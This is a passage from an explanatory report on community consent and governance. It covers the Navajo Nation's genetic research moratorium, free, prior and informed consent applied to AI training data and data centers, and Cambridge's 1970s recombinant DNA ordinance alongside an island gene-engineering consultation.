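All this slows research, but it gives the Nation bargaining power. When Johns Hopkins University wanted to test a children's vaccine, it first offered only the test vaccine for free. The Nation negotiated two more years of free vaccine for everyone, which saved the Indian Health Service several hundred thousand dollars.

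Some universities help enforce these rules. The University of Arizona's *Research Involving Native Americans or International Indigenous Populations* (2026) requires researchers to attach proof of tribal approval when they apply to the university's own board, or to discuss alternatives with its staff if they cannot get it in time.

### The 2002 resolutions

The Navajo Nation Council bill *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024) traces the moratorium to a work session in August 2001, when the Council's health committee told the board to prohibit genetic studies and prepare educational material for the public while the Nation worked out a policy. The committee put this into a resolution in April 2002, and a second resolution that year halted genetic research within the Nation until the Council amended the research code.

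The moratorium has no end date, so genetic research stays forbidden until the Council lifts the ban. Many other moratoria expire after a set number of months unless officials renew them.

Begay, Teller and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, list distrust from past experience, exploitation, limited expertise and resources, and the lack of a policy among the reasons for the moratorium. The Nation could address the last two by training people and writing rules, but a religious objection is harder to meet. The University of Arizona's summary, referring to a central figure in Navajo religion, gives it as "Navajos were created by Changing Woman; therefore they know where they came from." This objection counts heavily against studies of ancestry, and less obviously against a study of kidney disease.

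Elected representatives made the decision, and it is unclear how many other people knew about it. According to a federal grant summary on the website Grantome, the Nation did not publicize the moratorium very widely, and views on it often conflicted. *Genetic Research in the Navajo Nation* (Robison-Greene, 2017) reports that many members opposed it, mainly because they wanted the medical benefits of genetic testing. However, the moratorium covers research, not tests that doctors order to diagnose patients.

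The moratorium also applies only on Navajo territory. In 2010 about 150,000 people lived on the Navajo Nation, while nearly 120,000 Navajo lived in nearby towns or in cities. A university in Phoenix or Albuquerque can ask those living elsewhere for DNA without entering Navajo territory. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Spicer, 2026) reports on a three-day meeting of 36 specialists about this gap. It remains unclear who should approve a study of Native people off tribal lands, and the participants proposed changes by tribes, universities and the national government. The moratorium also could not recall the blood and DNA samples that scientists already had, and some scientists kept using Navajo samples after 2002.

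### Why signatures did not protect the Havasupai

The Havasupai Tribe, whose reservation is in and around the Grand Canyon, had agreed to research and came to regret it. Robison-Greene dates its arrangement with Arizona State University to 1989. Many Havasupai had diabetes, and members gave blood hoping to find out why. The forms they signed were broad enough to cover behavioral disorders as well as disease. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration.

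Carletta Tilousi, one of the donors, learned of this in 2003 at a student's doctoral presentation. *Why the Navajo Nation Banned Genetic Research* recounts that some findings suggested the Havasupai did not originate in Arizona, contrary to the tribe's stories. Members worried that this could weaken their claim to their land. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the sides settled, no court decided whether a tribe has rights of its own over its members' samples.

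Each donor signed only for their own blood, but a finding about where the Havasupai came from affects every member of the tribe, including those who gave none. One donor's withdrawal would not have helped much, since the researchers could have reached the same conclusion from the other samples. The university's review board was also poorly placed to protect the group, because under federal rules a study's risks do not include the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, such as a weaker land claim.

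The Havasupai tribe made a collective decision at the start, when it agreed to the diabetes project, but it had no control over what the researchers did with the blood afterwards. Most of the Navajo board's phases deal with that later stage.

People sometimes cite the case as a cause of the Navajo moratorium, but Tilousi made her discovery a year after the moratorium began. The case better explains why the Nation kept the ban.

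### Ownership, control, access and possession

First Nations in Canada had been working on the same problem. In 1998, while they were planning a health survey of their own, they began to develop the principles now known as OCAP:

- Ownership means that a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns their personal information.
- Control covers every stage of research, from the first plan to the use of the results.
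- Access means that First Nations can see and use data about themselves wherever it is held.
- Possession is physical control of the data.

The CARE principles, which followed about two decades later, concern who benefits and who decides. OCAP also covers who physically holds the data. A community that holds its data can decline a request to use it, but one that owns data kept in someone else's freezer or server has to discover a misuse before it can object, and may then have to sue.

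In an earlier case, more than 800 Nuu-chah-nulth people in British Columbia gave blood for an arthritis study in the 1980s. The geneticist in charge, Ryk Ward, took the samples with him when he moved to Utah and later to Oxford, and scientists used them to study migration. The Nuu-chah-nulth got the samples back only in 2004, after Ward had died.

Possessing samples and data costs money because someone has to run the freezers and secure the servers. In the United States, the nonprofit NativeBio offers tribes an Indigenous-run place to store biological data. When a government keeps the data, a tribe depends on that government's rules. The Arizona Department of Health Services adopted a policy, effective April 2026, on the tribal health data it holds. According to the Native Nations Institute's *ADHS and Tribal Nations Advance Indigenous Data Sovereignty Policy*, the policy applies to the department's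 staff and contractors.

A tribe gains more control by taking back blood samples than by taking back data, because a laboratory can return a dataset and keep a copy, and the tribe has to trust that nobody did. The Navajo Nation requires researchers to hand over their data at the end of a study, which guarantees that the Nation has the data but not that nobody else does.

### Attempts to write a policy

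By 2017 the moratorium seemed close to ending. At a workshop in Albuquerque that August, Navajo officials met researchers and staff from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH's *Meeting Summary* lists a panel on cultural and spiritual views of genetics that included the review board's chair and a traditional healer. The Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported that leaders, researchers, tribal members and "even medicine men" largely agreed on allowing genetic research. But people who attend a workshop on lifting a ban may be more willing to lift it than the rest of the community.

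In February 2018 the Naabik'íyáti' Committee, to which all 24 Council delegates belong, set up a working group to draft a policy. The group met healers and hospital staff, trained people to teach others about genetics, and surveyed Navajo opinion. In 2019 its members published *Weaving the Strands of Life (Iiná Bitł'ool)*, a history of genetic research on their people (Begay, Garrison and colleagues). The pandemic then halted the group's meetings until October 2021, and by April 2024 the group was discussing a draft.

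The 2024 bill proposed to re-establish the group and recognize a policy statement that covers plants, animals and ecosystems as well as people. The Nation would own any intellectual property and products from the research and decide when to share the data. This claim is much stronger than most research contracts allow, and a drug company might refuse it. The claim would last long after the ban, so lifting the moratorium wouldn't return the Nation to the conditions of 2001.

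The bill gave the group fourteen votes. Ten belong to the Council, the health department, the review board and the earlier working group. The other four belong to a medicine person or spiritual advisor and three community representatives. The Navajo Nation Council (2025) advertised for applicants to those four seats and required no expertise in genetics. The seats were still blank in the Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026), for a February meeting where members were to discuss "initial work plans".

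By May the group had a healer and three community representatives, and the Navajo Nation Council's *Approved Agenda* (2026) for its meeting on the 18th included a review of the policy document. The Council's *July – December 2026 Meetings* lists a September 11 work session as canceled. The moratorium still appears to be in force in December 2026, more than 24 years after it began. Under the 2024 bill, the group's members serve until a new Council takes office in January 2027, or up to six months longer if nobody has replaced them. The next Council may therefore have to appoint much of the group again before the group can finish its work.

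### What the refusal costs

Geneticists learn what a variant does by comparing many people. If few Navajo take part, a test may miss a harmful variant common among them or wrongly flag a harmless one. NIH's *Navajo Genetic Toolkit* (2021), the summary of a grant to Diné College, describes high rates of genetic disease among Navajo people and attributes the limited research on it partly to their absence from studies. Grant applicants have reason to stress the need, but the connection is plausible. About one in 2,000 Navajo babies is born with a severe immune deficiency that is usually fatal without treatment. Scientists identified the mutation that causes it at about the time the moratorium began. Families with other rare disorders might reasonably want the same research done on theirs.

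Supporters of the moratorium can reply that data about Native people has often benefited others, and that a community that can say no gets better terms. The free vaccine is good evidence for the second point, but the Nation won it through the ordinary review of a trial it was willing to allow. That suggests the twelve phases already gave it bargaining power, and it is harder to show how much the moratorium added.

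The best argument for the moratorium is that it gave the Nation time to acquire expertise it lacked in 2002. Navajo scientists such as Katrina Claw and Nanibaa' Garrison now sit on the working group. CU Anschutz's *Photo Highlights 2025 Voices of the Diné* describes a two-day meeting in 2025 where guests received a new glossary of genomic terms in Navajo, and patients and their advocates spoke. A chapter meeting can now discuss a proposal in Navajo. But this argument weakens each year, because the expertise now exists and patients are still waiting.

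A member who disagrees with the moratorium has an option that an Amish dissenter lacks. She can join a study in Phoenix and remain Navajo, as long as she can travel there. But her DNA also carries information about her relatives, so the Nation loses some of its control whenever a member joins an outside study.

### Review of AI

A researcher who uses AI in a study on Navajo land already has to go through the board. Teachers College's *AI Tools in Research with Indigenous Communities*, a guide for researchers, warns that automated transcription and summarizing raise additional legal and cultural questions when the data is Indigenous. A board that controls where data goes could forbid a researcher to upload interview recordings to a commercial service. There is no well-known case of the Navajo board ruling on an AI system, however. Its code covers research, so a clinic that buys a diagnostic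 program, or a company that collects Navajo text from the web, may never need to apply.

Tribal governments also have to decide how their own offices use AI. In Marketplace's *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation* (2025), one interviewee imagines a short-staffed department that puts tribal data into a chatbot to write a grant application, which lets the developer train on the data. Whether the developer can do so depends on the service's terms, which a hurried employee may not read.

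In August 2025, the Cherokee Nation adopted an AI policy for its government and businesses. The policy lets a committee approve, limit or prohibit each proposed AI tool and use, according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*. The committee resembles a research review board, except that it oversees the government's own staff. In November 2025, the University of Oklahoma's *Sovereign Snapshot AI in a Tribal Context* reported that no tribe was believed to have passed a law regulating AI.

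The Navajo Nation has since begun a process for AI much like the one for genetics. In July 2026 Delegate Andy Nez introduced the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Naabik'íyáti' Committee* (2026), a bill to adopt an AI policy statement and create a working group. The Navajo Nation Council's *Approved Agenda* (2026) for August 13 listed it among the items that delegates pass together in a single vote. They evidently adopted it that month, because a November bill to appoint a Council member to the group, in the Navajo Nation Council's *Legislation 2026* (2026), cites the resulting resolution.

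The title of the AI bill mentions no moratorium. If the resolution doesn't contain one, the Nation's offices can keep using AI while the working group deliberates, whereas geneticists have had to wait. If the group worked slowly, people would get used to AI before the Nation had decided on its terms.

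## Free, prior and informed consent applied to AI

The Navajo Nation can turn researchers away because it governs the land where they want to work. Most Indigenous peoples have less power, and some live in states that deny they are Indigenous. Many therefore rely on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), the UN standard for decisions that affect them. The standard grew out of disputes over dams, mines and forced removals, and Indigenous organizations now apply it to AI.

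### What the words require

The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples uses the phrase "free, prior and informed consent" without defining it. UN bodies usually explain it word by word. Consent is free if nobody obtained it through threats, bribes or manipulation. It is prior if the people had time to decide before anyone authorized or began the activity. It is informed if they learned, in a language and form they understand, what the activity involves and how it could affect them. It is consent only if they decided through their own representatives and procedures and could have said no.

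The Declaration makes a refusal final only in some cases. Article 10 bars states from relocating a people without its consent, and Article 29 has a similar rule against storing hazardous materials on its land. Article 19, on laws and administrative measures, and Article 32, on projects that affect land or water, only require states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. A government that consults honestly, hears a refusal and goes ahead can argue that it has complied. Indigenous advocates answer that a government is not consulting in good faith if it would go ahead regardless of the answer.

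Because the Declaration is not a treaty, its legal force depends on other law. In the Philippines, a 1997 law forbids agencies from licensing a project on ancestral land without the community's prior consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) that a state must obtain consent for large projects that would have a major impact on a people's territory. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization is a binding treaty, but only about two dozen countries have ratified it, and it mostly requires them to seek agreement rather than obtain it.

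Canada passed a law in 2021 that commits the government to making federal law consistent with the Declaration. Canadian courts have held that the duty to consult gives no general veto. They have also held that where a nation has proved title to land, the government needs its consent or a strong justification for proceeding without it. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it said it understood FPIC as meaningful consultation that need not end in agreement. Australia endorsed the Declaration in 2009 but has never made it part of domestic law, as an Aboriginal land councillor complained at a United Nations meeting in July 2026.

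### The UN experts on data and AI

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a group of independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council, applied the standard to data in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025). The experts wrote that anyone who collects data about Indigenous peoples should have their free, prior and informed consent, including for its use by generative AI. They also extended Indigenous sovereignty to "algorithmic models and artificial intelligence systems", so a people could claim some control over a model as well as the data used to train it, but they didn't say how much. Māori speech made up about 0.2 percent of the audio that OpenAI used for Whisper, and it is unclear what share of the decisions about the model that should give Māori.

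The experts changed some of their advice between the May 2025 draft and the final version, which the United Nations published that August. The draft called for strict regulations that would require AI systems to recognize Indigenous data, and it acknowledged that many states had not yet put FPIC into law. The final text drops both passages and adds a demand that states and public and private bodies return Indigenous data they acquired earlier, including data they took without consent. The advice is not binding, and a United Nations draft resolution from October 2025 encouraged states only to "consider implementing" it.

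The Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI at its July 2026 meeting, where speakers made more specific requests. The International Indian Treaty Council asked for a study of data centers, especially their water use, and support for peoples calling for a moratorium on them. A Russian legal scholar proposed a global plan of action on AI and Indigenous rights, with a complaints mechanism. Action for Human Rights proposed Indigenous councils with a veto over public AI projects. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in its statement *EMRIP19* (2026), objected that companies and governments were already compiling Indigenous languages, faces and oral histories without consent. It said that clicking a box or accepting terms of service is not free, prior and informed consent, because collective knowledge requires a collective decision.

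Canada, the European Union, Mexico and Colombia endorsed the principle, and Canada said that AI can support Indigenous languages only when it is developed with free, prior and informed consent. None of the four explained what it would do if an Indigenous people refused consent. New Zealand's delegate talked about the growth of the Māori economy and did not mention consent. The panel made no decisions, but its recommendations were to go into the Expert Mechanism's annual report to the Human Rights Council.

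### Training on Indigenous material

Prior consent is no longer possible for much of the material in today's models. Spotted Elk, reporting for Grist on a UN event about Indigenous peoples and AI, writes that companies typically train on text, images and videos from the internet without agreement from the communities concerned.

Two articles of the Declaration apply most directly. Article 31 recognizes a people's right to control its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Article 11 requires states to provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. The Expert Mechanism's draft bases the right to data on more than a dozen articles but leaves out Article 11, although it seems to fit best when a company has already trained its model. Both articles impose duties on states, so a people with a complaint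 against an AI company would need its government to pass a law or bring a case.

It is also unclear what material the standard should cover. The Expert Mechanism defines Indigenous data as anything "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples". That plainly includes a recording of an elder's story, but it also includes a journalist's report on a tribal council's misconduct. If a council could withhold consent for everything written about its people, it could try to keep criticism of itself out of AI systems. The draft partly anticipates this problem, warning that the same rights cannot apply uniformly to all types of data.

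Leaving the material out can also do harm. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii at McGill University, told the July meeting that much of the material available to a model about her community, even in Hawaiian, may come from outsiders. A model trained without the community's own sources would rely even more on outsiders' accounts. That is a good reason for developers to ask for consent, and perhaps for some communities to give it, but it doesn't entitle developers to assume it.

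### AI in services for Indigenous people

When a public agency introduces AI, Article 19 is the natural basis for consent, because the agency is taking an administrative measure that may affect the people it serves. The final UN study gives an example from Russia. In 2024, Indigenous peoples of the Yamalo-Nenets region agreed with the regional government to turn a database about their communities into an AI-based platform. Officials intend to use it to direct housing and economic support, especially to poor families and those with few or no reindeer. The study doesn't report how the peoples reached this agreement or whether they could have refused it, so this may have been consent or only consultation.

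A service can also harm a people through the categories it uses. The study reports that India's program to digitize land records ignored collective ownership and dispossessed Adivasi (Indigenous) communities. An AI system that learned from those records would probably reproduce the error. Asking each landholder to consent would not have revealed the problem, because the lost right belonged to the group.

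The standard is weaker where a private company runs the system. Supermarkets in New Zealand have introduced facial recognition, which has already misidentified Māori shoppers. A supermarket's security system is not a state measure, so Article 19 does not clearly apply unless the government regulates such systems. Māori shoppers can go elsewhere only if another supermarket nearby doesn't scan faces.

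A people that consents to a service may still not control who sees its data. A speaker at the July meeting pointed out that the CLOUD Act, a US law, can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and argued that FPIC "cannot survive a foreign subpoena". Such demands must go through a legal process, but the people whose data is sought need not be involved.

### Data centers on and near Indigenous land

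Data centers are the AI activity most similar to the mines and dams for which the standard was made. The largest, called hyperscale data centers, can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to Mongabay. Article 32 specifically mentions projects that use a people's water. Tribal nations in the United States can also refuse a data center on their own land without relying on the Declaration, and in 2025 and 2026 many had to decide whether to accept one.

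KGOU's *As data centers eye Oklahoma, tribes weigh the costs* (2026) reports that on February 25 the General Council of the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma posted the agenda for a March 7 meeting, which included a proposed non-disclosure agreement with a data center startup. That left Glen Chebon Kernell, a council representative, about a week to prepare citizens, many of whom knew little about AI. He raised his concerns at a gathering he helped organize on March 3. Buffalo's Fire's *Seminole Nation bans data center development on tribal lands* (2026) adds that the startup had also asked for a letter of intent, and that Kernell introduced the resolution to stop the project.

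The council passed the resolution by 24 votes to 0. Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands* quotes the text, which imposes a moratorium on hyperscale data centers and on "the advancement of generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) technology" within the Nation. While the moratorium lasts, the resolution forbids even inquiries and discussions with anyone who wants to build a data center of any size. This prevents a company from negotiating quietly with a few officials, but it also prevents the Nation from finding out whether a better offer exists. The clause on generative AI doesn't make clear whether a citizen or a tribal office may still use a chatbot.

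The Cherokee Nation, also in Oklahoma, took months to decide. Carroll (2026), in *Native American Tribe Bans Construction of Hyperscale Data Centres*, reports that the Nation consulted its citizens and that 64 percent of those who answered a survey opposed data centers. In August 2026 Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. announced a ban on hyperscale data centers. The survey was advisory, and the people who answered it may have felt more strongly than those who did not. But Cherokee citizens had much longer to learn about the question than the Seminole did.

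The ban applies to land that the Cherokee Nation owns or that the federal government holds in trust for it. Other people own much of the land inside the reservation. The Nation says it will not consider a project on that land unless the developer consults its government and citizens, according to KGOU's *Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data centers on tribally owned, trust lands* (2026). It can withhold its support, but it may not be able to stop construction. Tribal Business News reports that several hyperscale projects in Oklahoma have advanced through city governments without formal tribal consultation. In New York, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation has sued over a facility that borders its territory. A data center on neighboring land can draw on the same water and power as one on tribal land, so these nations can still bear some of the burden of a project they refused to host.

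Some proposals came from inside a tribal government. In November 2025 the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's National Council considered a bill for a technology park with a data center on a ranch the Nation had recently acquired. The activists Jordan Harmon and Mackenzie Roberts had organized town halls about it, and citizens protested outside the council's meeting. Harper (2025) reports in *Mvskoke Tech Park plan crashes* that the bill failed by 4 votes to 11. According to TIME's *Jordan Harmon and Mackenzie Roberts* (2026), the council cited a lack of transparency and possible long-term damage to farmland.

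Other nations want data centers. The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta has announced a 650-megawatt one and holds 51 percent of the project. Mongabay's account doesn't describe how the nation's members approved it. A majority stake gives the nation a share of the income and a say in later decisions, which is more than most consent agreements provide. But it also gives the nation's leaders a financial reason to overlook members' objections.

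In 2025 the Anacé people of northeastern Brazil asked federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data center, saying the project violated their right to consultation. That right is binding in Brazil, which has ratified Convention 169, but by July 2026 the case had made no progress.

### Who signs for a people

Roberto Anacé, the community's leader, told Mongabay that the TikTok project had separated relatives and caused fights. A developer who needs only one signature has a reason to look for whoever is most willing to sign. Even an elected council may not reflect what people want at a given moment. On October 6, 2026, the Northern Cheyenne council in Montana unanimously banned data centers, including any already in progress. Buffalo's Fire's *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (2026) traces the ban to a 2025 proposal that stalled when the previous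 council was ousted. If a company had signed an agreement during that turmoil, it could have claimed consent from a council that was no longer in office.

One remedy is for a people to decide in advance who may consent to what, and to publish the rule so that outsiders cannot choose their own signatory. The rule could require a vote of all members for a data center and leave smaller matters to a committee. This works less well for a language, whose speakers may belong to many nations. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori organization that has written a framework for governing AI, is a partial answer. Mongabay reports that leaders from 85 tribal nations meet each quarter to make sure its work follows their priorities. Such a body could negotiate with a large developer, though a tribe that disagreed would still need a way to withhold its own recordings.

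### Consent after the plan is fixed

In the Seminole case, the company wanted secrecy before most citizens had heard of the project. A non-disclosure agreement may protect trade secrets, but it can also prevent officials from telling citizens what they need to know to give informed consent. By the time a company can release the details, it may have chosen the site and arranged the power supply, which will make refusal seem much more expensive.

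The obvious remedy is to ask earlier and let people discuss the answer in public. The Cherokee Nation's task force recommended a permanent advisory committee to evaluate proposals and join consultations, so that citizens would not have to start from nothing each time. Te Kāhui Raraunga has written guidance for tribal leaders on what to consider before they sign anything. At the July meeting, a representative of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, suggested that engineers include FPIC in technical standards for AI systems. This would affect many products at once, but only if Indigenous experts can afford to attend the meetings where engineers write the standards.

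### Consent to uses that nobody can foresee

The Havasupai signed forms broad enough to let researchers use their blood for studies the tribe had never imagined. Permission to train a general-purpose model is broader still. A recording that a community provides for a translation tool could also help the model imitate a speaker's voice or identify people by their accents, and the developer may not discover these abilities until after training.

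Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway told the meeting that respect for Indigenous rights, including FPIC, must apply "across the entire life of AI systems". An essay in the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026) similarly proposes consent at design, deployment, evaluation and revision. For example, a community might first let a developer collect recordings, then decide separately whether to allow training, whether to allow the model's release after seeing test results, and whether to allow any substantially new use. Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga License works partly this way, because its guardians can change the terms as circumstances change.

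Repeated requests to renew consent can burden a community. The Expert Mechanism's draft reports that many Inuit in Greenland are tired of constant research that brings them no noticeable benefit, and a developer who returned with a new request every few months would add to that fatigue. A community could reduce the work by approving a list of uses in advance and requiring a new decision only for others. Renewal also stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because anyone can then copy and adapt the model. A community should probably treat that release as permanent and decide on it as carefully as it would a sale of land.

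### Data that cannot be withdrawn

A people that changes its mind about a recording can ask for the file back, but a model already trained on it will usually retain its effects. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers in response to each example, and the effects of one recording are mixed with those of all the others. Deleting the file from the training data does not change those numbers.

The surest remedy is to train the model again without the recording. This can be extremely expensive for a large model, and it is possible only if the developer kept a record of the training data. Researchers are also working on "unlearning", which alters a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data, but it is difficult to verify that nothing remains. A company could meet the UN experts' demand for the return of data by sending back every recording, and still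 keep using the model trained on them.

Regulators can order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A regulator would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a model with hundreds of millions of users over a small part of its training data, but the threat might still persuade developers to ask for consent first.

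A community that wants to be able to change its mind can keep its material out of training. It could instead host an archive that a model searches when someone asks a question, and close the archive if it later objected to how people used the answers. The developer would have to agree not to store or train on what the model retrieved. This arrangement would suit stories, place names and historical documents, but it would help much less with speech recognition, because a model has to learn the sounds of a language before it can transcribe them.

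## Biotechnology decisions in Cambridge and on two New England islands

An organism that escapes or is released can breed, so it can be as hard to take back as a recording used to train a model. In 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge that risk when Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different species, often inside bacteria. Forty years later, people on two islands off the Massachusetts coast began to discuss whether scientists should genetically engineer the islands' wild mice.

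### The pause in Cambridge

In 1974 many biologists agreed to put off the recombinant DNA experiments that worried them most, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to discuss how to resume safely. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the dispute, recounts that the university announced the required public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements, that the notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and that few people came.

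The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* and called hearings. He had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also sensibly asked whether such work would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the country's most crowded cities. In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. *Current Opinion*, an account by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, says the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, but Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work.

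The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In the letter naming its members (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two other designs. He expected that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would compete to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among them, and he thought he would struggle to find any who had not already taken a side.

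He therefore picked Cambridge residents from different occupations and neighborhoods, including a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. The city's health commissioner was the first chair and another member was an infectious disease doctor, so the board had some medical knowledge. It was not entirely neutral, because one member, the Tufts University sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, whose members had helped to raise the alarm.

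The board could hire scientific consultants and clerical staff with Sullivan's approval. It could also ask the universities for laboratory plans and for reports from their own safety committees. The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They required the researchers to show that the work was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

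### The board's conditions

The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. On February 7, 1977, the council turned almost all of its recommendations into law by a vote of 9 to 0. Vellucci had proposed a ban, but he lost and joined the majority. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required each institution to do the following, among other things:

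- Write a manual of its procedures and train all laboratory staff in safety.
- Give a seat on its safety committee to at least one community representative with no ties to the institution, subject to approval by the city's health board.
- Use only organisms that the NIH had certified as unlikely to spread to people, if the experiment needed a P3 laboratory.
- Test the engineered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
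- Try to detect whether the organisms were surviving inside laboratory workers, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

The ordinance banned any experiment more hazardous than those allowed in a P3 laboratory. It created a city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories, and it let the city fine violators $200 a day or close their laboratories.

This is good evidence that lay people can judge a technical risk if they have enough time and staff. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that it had "exercised sober judgement" (*DNA Eventually*). The board's report pointed to another advantage of a lay panel. The board members never worried that a ban would lose the universities grants or drive away researchers. A panel of local biologists might have found that concern hard to ignore.

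It is harder to say whether the board judged the risk better than the NIH had, because the board mostly built on the NIH's guidelines. Its task was also narrow. Sullivan had asked about public health, and the board set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, thinks people in the debate concentrated on accidents and completely ignored deliberate misuse.

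### Biotechnology companies after the ordinance

Some scientists thought the rules would put Cambridge at a disadvantage. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or farther away. Yet the Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world, and about 90 of its communities had passed their own recombinant DNA rules by 2024.

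The company Biogen began looking for an American laboratory site in 1980. It discovered that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and it worked with the city to write new ones that covered commercial production. A Biogen executive preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees but refused an annual public review of its permit, which could have closed a plant it had already spent millions of dollars on. The council replaced that review with an annual inspection and passed the new ordinance in 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against.

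Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to open in Somerville, a neighboring city that had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It opened in Boston after further protests, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. Later, banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had passed the city's review before they would lend or lease to it.

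Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance anchored the industry by creating an unexpectedly "business friendly environment". But the ordinance was probably not the main reason companies came. Biogen's advisers insisted on being near MIT or Harvard, and biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where companies chose towns with lenient rules. The Cambridge case better supports the narrower claim that companies planning an expensive building may prefer strict rules to unsettled ones.

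The public became less involved as the industry grew. Nobody came to the 1982 hearings to oppose Biogen's expansion. A few weeks later, a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. By then Vellucci wanted the jobs and taxes. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled him saying privately that he wanted the company in the city but would "roast" it at the public hearing. In the 1990s an industry group offered other towns a model ordinance that replaced public hearings with decisions by the local health board.

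Cambridge still bans work at the highest level of containment and requires community representatives on safety committees. Under the rules in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), companies must renew their permits each year, but the city can refuse renewal only if a company has seriously broken the rules. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that residents "feel protected by the process" and that recent disputes over laboratories have been about nuisances and housing. The department helps run that process, so it is partly assessing its own work.

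### Mice Against Ticks

Harvard had already planned its laboratory when most Cambridge residents heard about it. They could refuse it or add conditions, but they had no part in designing the research. Researchers from MIT and Tufts gave people on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard more influence by consulting them before the experiments began.

Both islands have very high rates of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks. Many of the ticks pick it up from white-footed mice. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, proposed engineering these mice to produce antibodies against the bacterium and pass that ability to their young. Releasing enough of them on an island might reduce the disease for decades. Because no resident could opt out of living among the mice, *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) treats the decision as one for local government rather than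 a matter of each person's informed consent.

In June and July 2016 the team described its options to about 30 people at a Nantucket health board meeting, to health officials from the six towns of Martha's Vineyard, and to about 100 residents and visitors at a library there. It first asked whether the mice should resist Lyme disease, ticks, or both. Resistance to ticks could also reduce the other diseases that ticks carry. In a show of hands, people strongly preferred both.

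The team also asked where the added DNA should come from. Using DNA from other species would have made the work faster and could have allowed a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more offspring than usual and so spreads from a few released animals. A smaller majority seemed to prefer using only DNA from white-footed mice. The researchers adopted that plan and gave up the gene drive, so they would have to release many more mice. In a field with 100 wild mice in spring, for example, they might add 300. They expect predators and limited food would still keep the autumn population to its usual maximum of 500 to 800.

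The evidence for this second preference is thin. The team took no show of hands on it and relied on conversations after the meetings, some of them perhaps with visitors. Najjar, Normandin and colleagues (2018), in *Driving towards ecotechnologies*, nevertheless call it the "majority community preference". Esvelt is a coauthor of both papers, so most of what is known about these meetings comes from the project itself. But the researchers could easily follow even a tentative preference, because they had not yet built a mouse. If they had asked five years later, the same request might have meant discarding five years' work.

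The health boards later appointed a steering committee for each island, with a vocal skeptic on each. WBUR (2017) reported that residents could stop the whole project. That power seems to rest mainly on the researchers' promise, though they would also need federal approval for a field trial. The chairman of Nantucket's health board, Malcolm MacNab, said in MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme* that the project would fail "unless it is accepted by the island". He wanted the final decision to be made by Town Meeting, the assembly in which a New England town's voters decide local questions, rather than by his board.

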